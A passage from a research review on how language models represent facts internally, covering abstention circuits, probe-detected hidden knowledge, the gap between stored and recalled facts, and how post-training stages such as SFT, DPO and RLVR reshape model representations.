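Replacing the single features with a direction based on the average difference between known and unknown names gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the unknown-name value into a question about a known name strongly increased abstention. Copying the known-name value into a question about an unknown name had little effect, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and keep it declining to answer. In Gemma, this second test had the stronger effect, so the direction seems to contribute to abstention without being enough to produce it alone. Models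 distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but how much any one signal contributes to ordinary abstention is uncertain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, approached the problem from the other end, starting with the model's decision. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens:

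margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

A negative margin means the model leans towards abstaining. The margin's sign matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time. Dividing the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward sublayers showed that components in earlier layers pushed the models towards answering. Those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly. On average, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

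A small classifier that read the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at judging when to answer. The models therefore contained information about whether a question could be answered that their decisions did not fully reflect. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples, its success does not show that a model could use this information without further training.

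These models seem to start by preparing an answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Differences in post-training or in the questions could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing information, few of which depended on whether the model recognized a name.

### Right answers that models rarely give

A model that answers wrongly may still contain signs of the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and counting how often the correct one scores higher:

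K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

The scores can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one. The internal score comes from a probe trained on questions that were not in the test.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with the same number as a BMW engine. For Gemma 2 9B, the candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

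| Score | Correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer true, P(True) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 8 of 8 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, but the probe ranked both correct answers above it.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three finished models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. The internal score averaged 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models differ greatly in how much of their internal information reaches their outputs.

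The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to samples that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

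Recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one, and the probe was itself trained, so a high K does not mean that a better prompt would get the model to produce the answer. The study shows that finished models can contain more information than they express, but because it did not test the base models, it does not show that post-training caused the gap.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

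Newer studies test for the same gap using prompts, without access to hidden states. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage from the original article. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer all four ordinary questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

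GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that such models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that did not count as stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helped models recall facts they had already stored.

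Larger models mainly stored more facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while a growing share of the failures came from recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of rare facts and 99.5% of popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. The largest models may therefore do poorly on rare facts more because they have trouble recalling them than because they lack space to store them.

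The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model passes all four other tests. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, 96% of facts would count as stored and only 41% as known. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. The 95% figure is also for Wikipedia facts, which are relatively prominent, so it can't be extended to the obscure facts in Li's survey.

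Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that many recall failures occur at the start of an answer. They gave 16 instruction-tuned models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers with at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models, even at 70 billion parameters.

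The cue also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. As a control, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that fitted the same type of answer and was about equally likely beforehand. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models recognized some correct beginnings, but this modest preference suggests that part of the benefit came from the hint.

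*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) links such errors more closely to post-training. In many false answers from instruction-tuned models, the right answer had a substantial probability but the model gave a wrong one, and this happened more often in larger models. Probabilities concentrated on particular wordings differently in these failures than in correct answers. This pattern appeared in instruction-tuned models of every size but not in base models. It fits the evidence that post-training sharpens probabilities, but the comparison doesn't separate the stages of post-training.

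### What the separate training stages change

Few studies of model internals separate RLHF from SFT, and those that compare training stages mostly examine general features of the network rather than facts or abstention. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared an SFT model and a reinforcement-learning model with their common base model. Both shared most of their features with the base model, but the rarer features specific to each differed markedly. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that SFT moved internal structures further from the base model than reinforcement learning did. Models trained with reinforcement learning from an SFT checkpoint mostly stayed close to it, and DPO may preserve more of the original structure than SFT.

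If this holds for factual knowledge, SFT may be a more likely cause of lost facts than the preference training that follows it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews related evidence, including a 2024 result by Lee and colleagues that DPO, a form of preference training, can suppress toxic text by bypassing the ability to produce it, which the model learned in pretraining, without erasing that ability. This result does not concern facts.

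Most of the models whose hidden states researchers have examined are small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues say their method was too resource-intensive to test on larger ones. The familiar-name effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model, so results from small models may not apply to the leading chatbots.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. During RLVR, unlike the two earlier stages, the model's hidden states varied in steadily fewer independent ways. On problems from a mathematics competition, the RLVR model did better than the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. RLVR had made common solutions easier to reach and some rare ones harder. This fits the idea that sharpening lowered Olmo 3's PopQA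 scores, although this evidence comes from mathematics.
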